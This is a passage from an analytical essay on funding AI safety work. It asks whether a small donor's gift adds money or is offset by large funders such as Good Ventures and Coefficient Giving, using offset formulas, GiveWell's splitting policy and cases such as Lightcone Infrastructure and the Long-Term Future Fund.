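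Shulman also raised an objection to his own argument. If the donor's research is good, she could publish it and let a foundation pay for the project, which would leave her with $10,000 for something else. This objection is weaker when grantmakers have too little time to read what people send them, because the donor's money can then reach the project months before a foundation looks at it. One commenter on Shulman's post thought that people who work in a field were especially likely to find small gaps worth filling at once, without taking up a large funder's attention.

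For donors without that kind of knowledge, Shulman recommended a donor lottery, in which people pool their money and a random draw picks who decides where it goes. A donor who puts $10,000 into a $1 million lottery has a 1 percent chance of directing the whole million. She still directs $10,000 on average, but she only has to do the research if she wins, when the larger sum justifies doing it properly. The same commenter pointed out that someone who enters a lottery this year can't easily promise a growing charity money for next year.

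Shulman thought that much of the success he had seen among smaller donors came from their different values. From 2012, Nick Beckstead and an anonymous donor used a shared fund to support new organisations, some of them working on AI risk. They cared more about the long-run future than most funders did, and they knew the field well enough to give years before Open Philanthropy entered it. Beckstead, who later worked there, thought the grants had gone well, but had more trouble finding equally promising and neglected projects once Open Philanthropy was funding the same areas.

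The case is encouraging, but as Shulman acknowledged, Open Philanthropy's later interest doesn't prove that the early gifts did more good than its last dollar. Beckstead had also recommended some of Open Philanthropy's own grants in these areas, so its decision to follow him wasn't an independent check on his judgement. In December 2026, a donor can no longer be early to AI safety as a whole, but could still be early to a particular project or to a kind of research that large funders don't yet believe in.

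### The claim of 2 to 5 times

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that it could typically point outside donors to projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. If a small donor could find similar projects, she would do much better than Shulman's minimum. Like Shulman, Open Philanthropy based its claim partly on the fact that Good Ventures declines some outstanding projects and that some groups need a wider range of backers. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from recognisably European funders.

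Many of its strongest grantees also want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their money. If a grantee won't take more than it raises elsewhere, an outside dollar can bring in about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This could explain much of the claimed advantage. Take the value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar as 1, and suppose that each dollar does v units of good at the grantee. The outside dollar and the dollar it unlocks do 2v units between them, but Good Ventures loses the 1 unit it would have achieved elsewhere. The outside donor has therefore added:

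2v − 1

The donor adds 2 units if her grantee is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant (v = 1.5) and 5 units if it is 3 times as good (v = 3). An advantage this small would be enough to produce the whole range from 2 to 5.

Open Philanthropy also argued that other donors could correct its blind spots. It had been slow to expand its technical safety work, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting some of this kind of work. This is a fairly good example of independent donors funding work that the large funder later wished it had supported sooner. Open Philanthropy's comparison with climate change is less convincing. It estimated that philanthropists gave roughly 20 times as much to reduce climate risk in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024. That may be a reason to give more to AI safety, but it applies equally to Good Ventures' marginal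 dollar, so it can't explain why an outside dollar would do 2 to 5 times as much good.

The funder was judging its own marginal grants, and it didn't publish the calculation. It also wanted to attract more donors, so it had some incentive to report a high ratio. But its staff know its weakest grants better than any outsider does, and there are sound reasons to expect some advantage. I believe the advantage was real in 2025, though I wouldn't put much weight on the numbers.

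A small donor can't easily get the same advice. Open Philanthropy offered it to people giving at least $250,000 a year, and was advising more than 20 of them on AI safety, with a separate list of recommendations for each. Twenty-five donors like the one in the example, with $10,000 each, could pool their money in a lottery and let the winner ask for advice, though a single gift of $250,000 may not count as giving that much a year. A small donor could still benefit from a grantee's limit on Good Ventures' share of its funding, since her gift also counts as outside money, but she would first have to find out which grantees have one.

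The claim also predates Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending increase, which could have raised or lowered the ratio. Suppose a project that Good Ventures won't fund does 3 units of good per dollar, and the good done by Good Ventures' marginal dollar falls from 1 unit to 0.75 because it has already funded its better options. The ratio rises from 3 to 4, although the project hasn't improved. But if new donors have already funded the best projects that Good Ventures won't, the remaining ones will be weaker and the ratio may fall.

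A donor with a fixed charity budget only needs to compare projects. Someone still deciding how much to give to charity should look at the 3 units, as another commenter on Shulman's post argued more generally.

### What the last dollar implies for timing

If Coefficient Giving fully offsets a donor's $10,000 gift, the money in effect goes into Good Ventures' reserves. The donor has saved it for later instead of funding more work this year, and the funder will choose when and how to spend it. If she had put the money in a donor-advised fund, she would have received the same tax deduction and kept that choice.

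She therefore has three options to compare. Let v now stand for the good her $10,000 would do in the best project she can find today, L for the good it would do if spent where the large funder spends its last dollar, and W for the good she expects it to do if she invests it and chooses a project later. She should give to today's project if v is larger than both L and W. If L is 1, W is 1.3 and v is 2, she should give now. If v were only 1.2, it would still be larger than L, but she would do better to wait because W is larger.

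Transformative AI affects all three values. Cotra expected good projects to be unusually plentiful in the five to ten years before it arrives. If that is right, and it is now within ten years, waiting should look worse. Coefficient Giving now considers transformative AI more likely within a few years, in which case some of the best years for spending may already have passed. However, Cotra's window was a guess about an unprecedented situation, and it assumed that a great deal of money would arrive near the end.

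### Where the comparison breaks down

The value of a large funder's last dollar sets a minimum for the value of a small donor's gift only if the donor shares the funder's values. Good Ventures supports global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety, so if a small gift lets it save money, that money may later go to any of these causes. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy assumed that 30 to 50 percent of its money would go to longtermist work. If the saved money were divided the same way, a donor who valued only that work would get 30 to 50 cents of benefit from each dollar. She would get the full dollar if the funder kept a separate budget for long-term causes and saved whatever was left in it. Cotra's remarks to 80,000 Hours give some support to the idea of a separate budget, since she thought that someone focused on the long-run future would always rather wait for a better opportunity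 than spend on helping people today.

The funder might also spend its last dollar too late. Suppose $10,000 does 1 unit of good for AI safety if the funder spends it before transformative AI arrives, and none if it spends it afterwards. If there is a 40 percent chance that transformative AI arrives first, the funder's last $10,000 does only 0.6 units of good in expectation. A project that does 0.7 units today would then be a better use of the money, even though 0.7 is less than 1. The funder can reduce this risk by spending faster, as Coefficient Giving has begun to do, but it may not have enough staff or good projects to spend everything in time. Donors should therefore accept a somewhat lower standard if they expect transformative AI sooner than the funder does, and set a higher one if they expect it later.

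Even a donor who agrees with the funder about values and dates can't look up the standard, because there is no public figure for Coefficient Giving's AI safety bar. Open Philanthropy defined its 2023 bar by a private list of past grants. Cotra's floor was for research on pathogens, and the ratio of 2 to 5 is a multiple of an unknown quantity. The donor therefore has to ask why no large funder has paid for the project she is considering. If a grantmaker studied it and thought it was weak, that is some evidence that it would do less good than the funder's last dollar. If nobody has had time to read the proposal, the project could do far more good than the last dollar, and she will have to judge it herself.

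## Does a small gift add money, or does a large funder give less?

The donor in the example could give her $10,000 to the well-known research group that is waiting to hear from Coefficient Giving. The group may end up with $10,000 more, or Coefficient Giving may give it $10,000 less. GiveWell and Good Ventures have discussed this problem publicly since at least 2014. Their early examples are charities that distribute malaria nets or treat parasitic worms, but most of the reasoning also applies to AI safety.

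### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) starts with two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill the whole funding gap of the same charity. If either hears about the other's plan, that donor has a reason to give nothing and spend the money elsewhere. Each therefore does better by hiding their plan and waiting for the other to go first. GiveWell's preferred solution was for both to be honest and each give half.

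GiveWell had just faced this problem. A donor told its staff that he planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity. He thought SCI should get as much as $8.3 million, while GiveWell's target was $6.3 million. If GiveWell had counted his gift towards that target, it would have sent less money from other donors, and SCI would still have received $6.3 million. If he had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. They settled on $6.8 million, so his gift raised SCI's income by $500,000, an offset share of 50 percent. One reader, David Barry, suggested weighting each side's view by the money behind it. He calculated that SCI would then have gained only about $220,000, an offset share of 78 percent.

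Later that month, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II* offered a similar compromise to anyone who disagreed with its targets. The staff didn't want to cancel out a gift merely because the donor ranked the charities differently, but were much more willing to do so when a charity had as much money as it could use well. GiveWell consulted five long-standing supporters, who were mostly untroubled by this. One pointed out that all donations are fungible in the long run.

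Good Ventures announced its grants before most individuals gave. If it had waited until January and then topped up each charity to its exact target, an individual's choice of charity would not have affected how much each charity received. GiveWell conceded that a gift in one year might still lower the Good Ventures grant in the next, but thought the connection was weak, partly because it usually recommended grants in round numbers.

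If a foundation rounds its grants to the nearest $100,000, a $10,000 gift from someone else usually won't change the size of its grant. But about one time in ten, the gift will push the calculated amount below a rounding threshold, and the foundation will give $100,000 less. The donor can't know in advance which will happen, so the average offset is the same as it would be without rounding.

### Funging, matching and splitting

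By November 2015, GiveWell's top charities could use far more money than individuals were likely to give. Good Ventures needed a general policy, and GiveWell compared three options.

With *funging*, Good Ventures would wait to see what individuals gave and then fill the remaining funding gaps. Every charity would get what it needed, at the lowest immediate cost to Good Ventures, but individuals would have no reason to give to those charities. With *matching*, Good Ventures would give a dollar for every dollar from individuals. This would encourage them to give, but it would also let them decide how much Good Ventures spent and which charities got it. With *splitting*, Good Ventures would commit to funding a fair share of each gap, whatever anyone else did.

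GiveWell chose splitting, with Good Ventures giving the larger of two amounts. The first was the total of the funding gaps that GiveWell's staff thought someone had to fill, which came to $24.9 million. The second was half the total of a wider set of gaps that were attractive to individual donors and clearly better than cash transfers. That half came to about $44.4 million, so the full set must have been about $89 million. GiveWell chose 50 percent partly because a share based on forecasts of individual giving would effectively have been funging.

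The following year, Good Ventures replaced this rule with a budget that didn't depend on the size of the charities' gaps. Before that, in May 2016, Karnofsky had discussed the policies with S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali had never come across splitting in economics but found it defensible. The foundation publicly commits its money first, so other donors can see how much is left to raise without negotiating.

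The notes also describe a mixed policy, in which the foundation gives half of what a charity needs, waits for individuals to give, and then fills half of the remaining gap. Suppose a research group needs $300,000 and individuals are on course to give $60,000. The foundation gives $150,000 at first and another $45,000 later. If the donor adds $10,000, the later payment falls to $40,000, so the group gains $5,000. The table compares the four policies for the same group, assuming its gap stays open until the foundation has finished giving.

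| Policy | What the foundation does | What the group gains from her $10,000 | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | Waits, then fills the remaining gap | Nothing | 100% |
| Mixed | Gives $150,000, waits, then fills half of the remaining gap | $5,000 | 50% |
| Splitting | Gives $150,000 whatever others do | $10,000 | 0% |
| Matching | Gives $1 for each $1 from individuals | $20,000 | −100% |

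The offset share is negative for matching because the foundation gives more when she does. In another version of the mixed policy, the foundation makes sure the group reaches at least 80 percent of its goal, here $240,000. With $60,000 from individuals, the foundation would have to add $30,000 to its first payment, and a gift of $10,000 from the donor would reduce that addition to $20,000. If individuals had already given $90,000 or more, the foundation would add nothing, and the donor's whole gift would increase the group's total. She would therefore need to know how much everyone else was going to give.

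### Why a foundation might offset more than an ordinary donor

Economists call it *crowding out* when one party's giving leads another to give less. In the simplest model, a donor cares only about a project's total funding, so other people's gifts replace hers and crowding out is complete. Ali told GiveWell that much of the research of the previous 30 years had cast doubt on this model. Many people get a "warm glow" from contributing themselves, and some also want others to see them as generous, so they have a reason to keep giving even when someone else has offered to pay.

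A foundation's grantmakers probably behave more as the simple model predicts, because their job is to get good projects funded and they care little about who pays. If they notice a small gift and adjust for it, they may offset more of it than an ordinary donor would.

Ali also warned that people take time to respond to new incentives. In experiments where participants contribute to a common fund, their behaviour moves only gradually towards what theory predicts. He thought individual donors might take a couple of years to realise that Good Ventures was cancelling out their gifts. When a reader suggested that GiveWell try different policies in different years, Karnofsky was doubtful for a similar reason. He was concerned about donors' long-term habits, and a year or two of data wouldn't remove that concern.

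### Was splitting fair?

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Ben Hoffman argued that it made little sense for Good Ventures to split the funding of top charities with other donors. Good Ventures should have given these charities nothing if its last dollar would do more good than they would, and funded them completely if it would do less. Hoffman could see a case for holding back as a bargaining tactic, to stop other donors from leaving Good Ventures to provide all the funding. But those donors hadn't started to hold back, and he saw no reason for Good Ventures to do so before they did.

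Hoffman also objected to the 50 percent share, because Good Ventures was so much richer than GiveWell's other donors that he put its fair share at more than 80 percent. He thought splitting misled people, too. If Good Ventures supported a charity but left half of its funding gap open, donors would naturally conclude that money was scarce, when Good Ventures had billions in reserve. Hoffman called this "funding gap theater", though he accepted that nobody had meant to deceive. He suggested offering refunds to donors who felt misled.

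Karnofsky replied that individual giving was likely to grow, but would grow less if Good Ventures always paid for everything. He said a fair share had to reflect what individuals might eventually give, and 50 percent was within the range he would guess for the long run. Good Ventures did fully fund grants that he thought were much better than what its last dollar would fund. For grants that were only slightly better, he guessed that full funding would lose more good by pushing individuals' money to weaker charities than it would gain from Good Ventures' own money.

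That guess depends on where the displaced donors would go. Someone who gives to a malaria charity because GiveWell recommends it may not have a good second choice. Another critic of the policy thought that displaced donors might become scouts, looking for promising new projects for large funders to support later. This seems more likely in AI safety, where some small donors work in the field and hear about new projects early. But a large funder can discourage scouting as well as giving. Hoffman knew of several people who had put off investigating a charity because they didn't want to get in Open Philanthropy's way.

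### When an unfilled gap carries over

Under splitting, a small gift can also reduce what a foundation gives in later years. Shulman, in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016), pointed out that a charity that doesn't raise enough this year may still need the money next year. If a small donor fills part of the gap now, next year's gap will be smaller, and a foundation that always fills half of the gap will give less. Splitting comes closer to funging as more of the gap carries over.

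Shulman gave no formula, but a simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the foundation fills half of the funding gap every year, and 80 percent of whatever remains unfilled carries over to the next. The donor gives her $10,000 after the foundation has made this year's grant. Her gift makes next year's gap $8,000 smaller, so the foundation gives $4,000 less that year. The unfilled part is also $4,000 smaller, and 80 percent of that, or $3,200, carries over again. The foundation therefore gives $1,600 less in the year after that, then $640 less, and so on. In total, it gives about $6,667 less because of her $10,000 gift.

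For any share s that the foundation fills and any fraction c that carries over, the offset share φ is:

φ = sc + sc × (1 − s)c + sc × ((1 − s)c)² + … = sc / (1 − (1 − s)c)

| Share filled (s) | Fraction carried over (c) | Offset share (φ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The third row uses 80 percent, the bottom of the range that Hoffman thought fair. A more generous foundation offsets more of the small gift, because it would have paid for more of next year's gap. If the whole gap carries over, the foundation eventually offsets the entire gift, however small a share of the gap it fills each year. This may take a long time, though, since a foundation that fills 10 percent of the gap each year would offset only 19 percent of the gift in the first two years. The offsetting stops if the foundation leaves the field or transformative AI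 arrives before the gift is fully offset.

The formula assumes that nobody else reacts to the gift. If other small donors also give less because next year's gap is smaller, the charity gains less than the formula implies. The offset is also larger if the donor gives before the foundation has measured this year's gap. The foundation then subtracts half of her gift immediately, and the total offset in the example rises from 67 to 83 percent.

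How much of an unmet funding need carries over to the next year depends on what the money would buy. A charity that can't afford a batch of malaria nets this year will usually want to buy them next year. A research group that needs $10,000 for a workshop in March no longer needs it in April. Salaries are somewhere in between. If a group has to wait a year before hiring a researcher, it loses a year of her work, and next year's budget still includes only one year of her salary. But if the group already has enough for its planned staff, it saves an extra gift and needs almost that much less next year.

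GiveWell saw something like this with the Against Malaria Foundation, which it first recommended in 2011. By 2013, it was telling donors that the charity had limited room for more funding. Shulman's point is most worrying for a popular AI safety group with large reserves, and matters much less for a new group that can't yet pay its first employee.

### What is a partly offset gift worth?

The part of a gift that a large funder takes back is worth as much as the funder's last dollar, L. If a dollar does v units of good at the donor's chosen project, a dollar from her is worth:

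(1 − φ)v + φL

Suppose the project does 3 units of good per dollar and the large funder's last dollar does 1. If the large funder offsets none of her gift, her dollar does 3 units. If it offsets two thirds, her dollar does about 1.67, and if it offsets everything, her dollar does 1. A fully offset gift is therefore a transfer to the large funder, which isn't necessarily a waste. A GiveWell reader made a similar point in 2015, arguing that if Good Ventures had committed a fixed sum to good charities over time, any gift that displaced its money would still add to the total in the end.

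The donor can use the formula to compare the two projects. If the well-known group does 3 units of good per dollar and she estimates an offset of two thirds, her dollar does 1.67 units of good there. The small project that no foundation has looked at does 2 units per dollar, and nobody else will fund it, so her money does more good there. The two would be equal at an offset of 50 percent, so her decision depends on an estimate that she probably can't make precisely.

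The formula also applies to grantees that limit Good Ventures to half of their funding. If her dollar brings in another dollar from Good Ventures, the offset share is −1 and her dollar is worth 2v − L. When L is 1, this equals the 2v − 1 derived earlier.

If the project does less good per dollar than the funder's last dollar, offsetting improves the result. A dollar given to a project that does 0.5 units of good per dollar would do 0.5 if the funder ignored the gift, and 1 if the funder cut its own grant by the full dollar. So a donor who knows little about a project does less harm by choosing badly if a large funder is watching it closely.

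### The 2021 debate over small donations

The formula helps explain an argument that began when effective altruism seemed to have more money than it could spend. By 2021, large donors had committed about $50 billion to the movement, and some small donors wondered whether their gifts still mattered. In *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that they did.

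Todd's main example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy. If someone gives the centre $1,000, it may end up with $1,000 more, which should do about as much good as the last $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's grant. Or Open Philanthropy may give the centre $1,000 less next time and spend the money on another project for the long-run future. Todd thought some mixture of the two was likely, but that the donor had little reason to care because the money would do about as much good either way.

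In terms of the formula, Todd assumed that v and L were about equal. If both are 1, a dollar is worth 1 whatever the offset share. This reassures donors who only want to do as well as a large funder, but it doesn't help someone who has found a project three times as good and wants to keep that advantage.

A critic replied in November 2021 with a "red team", an attempt to find the weaknesses in a position. He started from the view that large funders had already taken the best opportunities. A small donor should therefore ask why Open Philanthropy hadn't supported a project, or what her money could add if it had. He then questioned whether the money Open Philanthropy saved would do any good. If it gave away a fixed amount every year, it would spend the money on another project, and Todd would be right. But if it funded everything above a fixed bar, or everything it had time to investigate,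 it would keep the money. He thought it most plausible that Open Philanthropy funded everything it had time to investigate.

His argument means that L in the formula is close to zero. With v at 3 and an offset of two thirds, a dollar would do 1 unit of good instead of 1.67, and a fully offset dollar would do none.

Todd answered that the bar isn't fixed. Large donors want to give most of their money away eventually, so when more money arrives, they lower the bar slightly and fund more. He illustrated this with donors who have $10 billion. The first $1 billion spent on a problem does 1,000 units of good per dollar, and the next $10 billion does 100. The donors spend $1 billion at the higher rate and $9 billion at the lower one, for an average of 190. If small donors add another $1 million, it does 100 units per dollar, which is below the average but equal to what the large donors' own last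 dollar does.

He also showed how offsetting could merely delay spending. Suppose the large donor plans to give $1 billion a year for ten years, and small donors give an extra $1 billion in the first year. The large donor should cut its first payment to $100 million and then give $1.1 billion in each of the other nine years. This cut offsets 90 percent of the small gifts in the first year, but the large donor later spends all the money it saved.

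Another reader objected that this kind of patience suits global poverty better than AI. Someone who waits a year to buy malaria nets may be able to buy more of them, but safety research that starts too late may be useless. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have risen about sixfold since 2024, so the reserves did not stay idle as the critic had feared. But money that Open Philanthropy saved because of a small gift in 2021 may have gone unspent for four or five years.

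Giving What We Can encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. In February 2022, Michael Townsend, then a researcher there, argued mainly that the critics were using the wrong comparison. Many people, he said, are choosing between giving money away and spending it on themselves, and a few thousand dollars could save a child's life. He thought that donors who cared about the long-run future should be able to do at least as well. This is a good reason to give, but it is little help in estimating how much less a large funder will give in response.

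Townsend briefly discussed whether large funders offset small gifts, using GiveWell's charities as his example. After a large increase in funding from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell had rolled over $110 million into the following year, so some gifts from 2021 would have an effect only when it spent that money. But Open Philanthropy had set its support for GiveWell's recommendations at about $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023, and said that modest changes in small donors' giving wouldn't alter that amount. Townsend added that if Open Philanthropy did cut a grant because of a small gift, it should spend the money on something about as good, and any loss would come from its own mistake.

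A small donor to AI safety has no such assurance. Coefficient Giving plans to keep growing as long as it finds good projects, which sounds more like a funding bar than a budget. If it gives one group less because of her gift, the money it saves may not go to any other AI safety project that year. The value of the offset part of her gift then depends almost entirely on what Coefficient Giving later does with its reserves.

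### Two cases from AI safety

Gavin Leech and his colleagues asked for money on Manifund, a website where projects raise funds in public, to update their 2023 overview of AI safety research (Leech 2024, *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*). They offered a basic version for $8,000, a more carefully checked one for $13,000, and one with a formal report for policymakers for $17,000. Neel Nanda, a regrantor (someone who gives away other people's money through the site), gave the first $8,000. The total soon reached about $10,000. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000, according to its record of the grant to Leech's organisation, *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*.

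Open Philanthropy's $5,000 may have displaced money from a smaller donor, which then carried over to the next year. By the time Open Philanthropy gave, Leech had told people to stop sending money, because a private donor had offered to pay the rest and work had begun. The private donor would probably have covered the $5,000 if Open Philanthropy hadn't. A donor later sent another $10,000, and part of it went to the 2025 edition. If Open Philanthropy had instead been filling a remaining gap, it might have given more when others gave less.

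It is also unclear what Open Philanthropy would have done if nobody had given the first $10,000. Matt Putz, one of its grantmakers, learned of the project from Austin Chen's *5 homegrown EA projects seeking small donors*, and commented that the project would have been eligible for one of its open calls for proposals. If Leech had applied there, Open Philanthropy might have paid for the whole project, in which case the early gifts would have saved Open Philanthropy money. But Chen hadn't realised that the call covered such projects, and Leech might never have applied.

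The case does show that a large funder may notice even a small project. Chen had assumed that Open Philanthropy mostly made grants of $100,000 or more, but Putz told him that his own team made many smaller ones. Putz also knew how much Leech had already raised, which a grantmaker needs to know to offset other people's gifts.

Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous capabilities of AI systems, is a much larger case. In November 2024, an individual donor published a review of 28 organisations, most of them working on AI policy, and put Palisade among his top five. He thought it had limited savings and could use more money to hire. A grantmaker then pointed out in the comments that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to Palisade. The grant was for $1.68 million and dated from June, five months before the review, according to Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General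 Support* (2024). Palisade therefore isn't an example of a small donor finding a group before a large funder did.

The reviewer distrusted Open Philanthropy's judgement on AI policy, so his rule of thumb was not to give to groups it funded. He seems not to have known about the grant. If someone who had studied 28 organisations could miss $1.68 million, a donor with less time can easily misjudge how much more funding a group needs. Asking the organisation directly would have been more reliable.

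Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* (2025) records a second grant of $1,843,463 in May 2025, about 10 percent larger than the first. The increase doesn't rule out that Open Philanthropy gave less because of the review and any gifts it inspired, since Palisade was hiring and its needs had probably grown. If Open Philanthropy had subtracted a $10,000 gift from the amount it would otherwise have given, the second grant would still have been larger than the first. Outsiders couldn't detect the difference, because $10,000 is only about half a percent of the total.

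Someone probably calculated the $1,843,463 grant from a budget, since the figure is not round. If the grantmaker took Palisade's planned spending and subtracted the income it expected from others, each outside dollar that the grantmaker knew about reduced the grant by a dollar. If the grant was a fixed share of planned spending, outside gifts did not change its size that year. Palisade's staff may know which method the grantmaker used, and a donor thinking of giving $10,000 could ask them.

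## Which gaps did large funders leave, and did small donors fill them?

Palisade Research already had a large funder when an individual donor recommended it. A small gift is more likely to increase total funding where large funders give little or nothing. Sometimes a foundation wants to support an area but makes grants slowly, which leaves a *gap of pace*. This gap closes when the foundation hires grantmakers or raises its budget. At other times the foundation has decided not to fund the work, even if its own staff think the work is good. This leaves a *gap of scope*, which faster spending does not close.

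The effect of a $10,000 donation depends on whether the large funder is slow to support a project or doesn't fund that kind of work. If the funder is merely slow, the donation mostly lets the project start a year or two earlier or survive until the funder's money arrives. A project outside the funder's scope will need other donors in later years too.

### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Asya Bergal, its outgoing chair, admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had not stayed fast and reliable as it grew. The FTX Future Fund then collapsed, and *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimated that this left annual funding several hundred million dollars below what people had expected twelve months earlier. Gifts from individuals also fell, which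 the Long-Term Future Fund's staff blamed partly on a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrencies.

In the summer of 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant to the fund with an offer of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Caleb Parikh, who ran the fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* (as calebp) that both sides wanted a grantmaker visibly independent of Open Philanthropy, partly so that people would feel freer to disagree with it. Open Philanthropy wasn't cutting back, since the $3.5 million maximum was more than its usual contribution of roughly $2.4 million for half a year. It had supplied 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022, when the fund paid out about $12 million.

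One of the fund's managers calculated that it needed $6.2 million for six months (Linch, 2023). This included about $1 million a month for projects above its bar and $200,000 for its share of running costs. Individuals were on course to give about $700,000, which Open Philanthropy's contribution would raise to $2.1 million, leaving the fund about two thirds short of its target.

| Date | From other donors | From Open Philanthropy | Total | Share of target |
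|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | about $1.1 million | about $2.2 million | about $3.3 million | 53% |
| 21 December 2023 | at least $1.75 million | $3.5 million | at least $5.25 million | about 85% or more |

Other donors therefore gave at least two and a half times the forecast in less than five months. Linch thought that some of this was not extra money but came from regular supporters giving earlier than usual. Claire Zabel, who wrote Open Philanthropy's part of the announcement, said its $3.5 million would probably have gone to other long-term projects otherwise. The field therefore gained closer to $1.75 million than to $5.25 million, and less if the donors would otherwise have supported other safety groups.

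Open Philanthropy made the same offer to a sister fund for building the effective altruism community. By December, donors had unlocked only $1.3 million of the $3.5 million on offer, which means they had given about $650,000. Individual donors did much more to fill the gap that was mainly in AI funding.

The money seems to have arrived when it was useful. Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, thought the next $430,000 from donors would pay for some of the best grants he had seen at the fund. Many applicants had just finished SERI MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and wanted to continue their projects. Habryka advised people to give immediately rather than in December, because he expected larger funders to have stepped in by then. The fund later confirmed on Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page that it had paid out both the donations it received there and the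 matching money.

The fund estimated the size of this gap itself, though, and the estimate depended on where it set its bar for grants. The fund was also slow to answer applicants, and another $10,000 would not have sped it up. The median wait was about four weeks, and some applicants waited much longer. The person who closed AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, said their experience with EA Funds had been a significant part of the decision.

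### Technical safety before 2025

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making technical safety grants while Open Philanthropy was slow to expand its own. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the fund in 2023, and it has raised about $30 million in three years.

The tactical fund's roughly $10 million a year was small compared with the gap. If the fund had spent all of it on technical research, it would have added a fifth to the $50 million or so that Open Philanthropy committed to such projects in 2024. A rough measure of the gap is the $183 million by which Open Philanthropy's total AI safety commitments rose in 2025, when it sped up its spending. The fund's $10 million is about 5 percent of that increase. The increase probably overstates the gap, since the field might not have been able to use so much money a year earlier.

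It is also unclear whether small donors contributed much to the tactical fund. Open Philanthropy offers to introduce donors to the fund if they give at least $250,000 a year, so much of the fund's money may come from donors of that size. Open Philanthropy also didn't name any of the fund's early grantees, so outsiders can't count how many of them it later supported.

The Long-Term Future Fund is a clearer example of small donors' money reaching technical safety in the slow years. It gave $316,000 to SERI MATS for an eight-week programme that paired new researchers with experienced ones. Open Philanthropy also funded the programme, now called MATS, and in 2025 named it among its successes. According to MATS, 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. But Linch warned that other funders would quite probably have supported any particular project on the fund's list of highlights,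 which included this one.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas making up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and it no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term. If its grants were around $750 million a year, the withdrawal affected less than $38 million a year across all causes. Berger relayed the decision in *An update from Good Ventures* and apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise.

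The announcement didn't list the areas. A small donor asked for a list because other funders would want to know where money was now short. Readers had to piece one together, and they named work on wild animals, invertebrates, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). They also named community building among *rationalists*, people who try to reason more accurately and were discussing the dangers of AI long before most others.

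Moskovitz answered questions about the decision for several days. He explained that he had enough money, but each area also took energy, attention and political influence, and he felt responsible for whatever his money supported. He said he had relied on other people's judgement and disagreed with the results too often, and would rather "leave potential value on the table" than continue.

Moskovitz once suggested giving a large sum to an independent organisation that would choose the grants. His team persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway, an objection that a larger budget would not have removed. Many people in San Francisco already associated him with a controversial district attorney because he had made a grant in 2019 to a group that later supported the attorney.

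Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had made the decision itself rather than leaving Open Philanthropy's staff to weigh the costs and benefits. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of the work than an ordinary rejection would be.

### How Lightcone Infrastructure survived

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, is the best-documented case of a group losing this funding. It operates LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalists, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw before the announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) describes $2.96 million in grants over two years, including a final "exit grant" of $370,000 for Lightcone's work other than LessWrong and some exploratory projects. After June 2024, Good Ventures would not fund LessWrong either.

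Lightcone had also lost the FTX Future Fund as a funder and had returned about half of the money the fund gave it. Its annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who had both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each. Tallinn continued to give through SFF, but at half the recommended rate, because he was recovering an advance that had helped Lightcone settle with FTX's creditors.

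In late 2024, Lightcone asked the public for $3 million. By the time the appeal closed in January 2025, it had raised a little over $2.1 million, about 70 percent of the goal. Habryka thought Lightcone would probably have had to close or make very deep cuts if it had raised less than $2 million. For 2026, Lightcone needed about $2 million to continue at the same level, and he expected it to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,458,355 from 69 supporters on one donation platform alone.

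Individuals therefore kept Lightcone going, at less than half its former size. The average gift on that platform was about $21,000, so donors who could give much more than $10,000 probably supplied a large part of the total. But $10,000 is still a noticeable amount to an organisation that came within about $100,000 of the level at which it might have closed.

Habryka believes that Lightcone is an unusually good use of money, because funders who thought it worth supporting could no longer pay. Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, has given some independent evidence for this. He said that LessWrong was strongly positive for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety, but his praise covered only LessWrong and its sister forum on AI alignment, not Lightcone's campus, Lighthaven. Lighthaven used about $400,000 of donations in 2025, plus $1 million for an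 interest payment left over from 2024. Together these made up around 45 percent of the $3.1 million in donations that Lightcone spent. Mikhail Samin, another member of the community, has advised against giving to Lightcone, saying he knew people who regretted their gifts after learning more about its policies.

### Conservative policy groups

The conservative AI policy groups that may not suit Good Ventures also have their own reason to want other donors. People judge advocates by who funds them, so recognisably conservative funders make a conservative group more credible.
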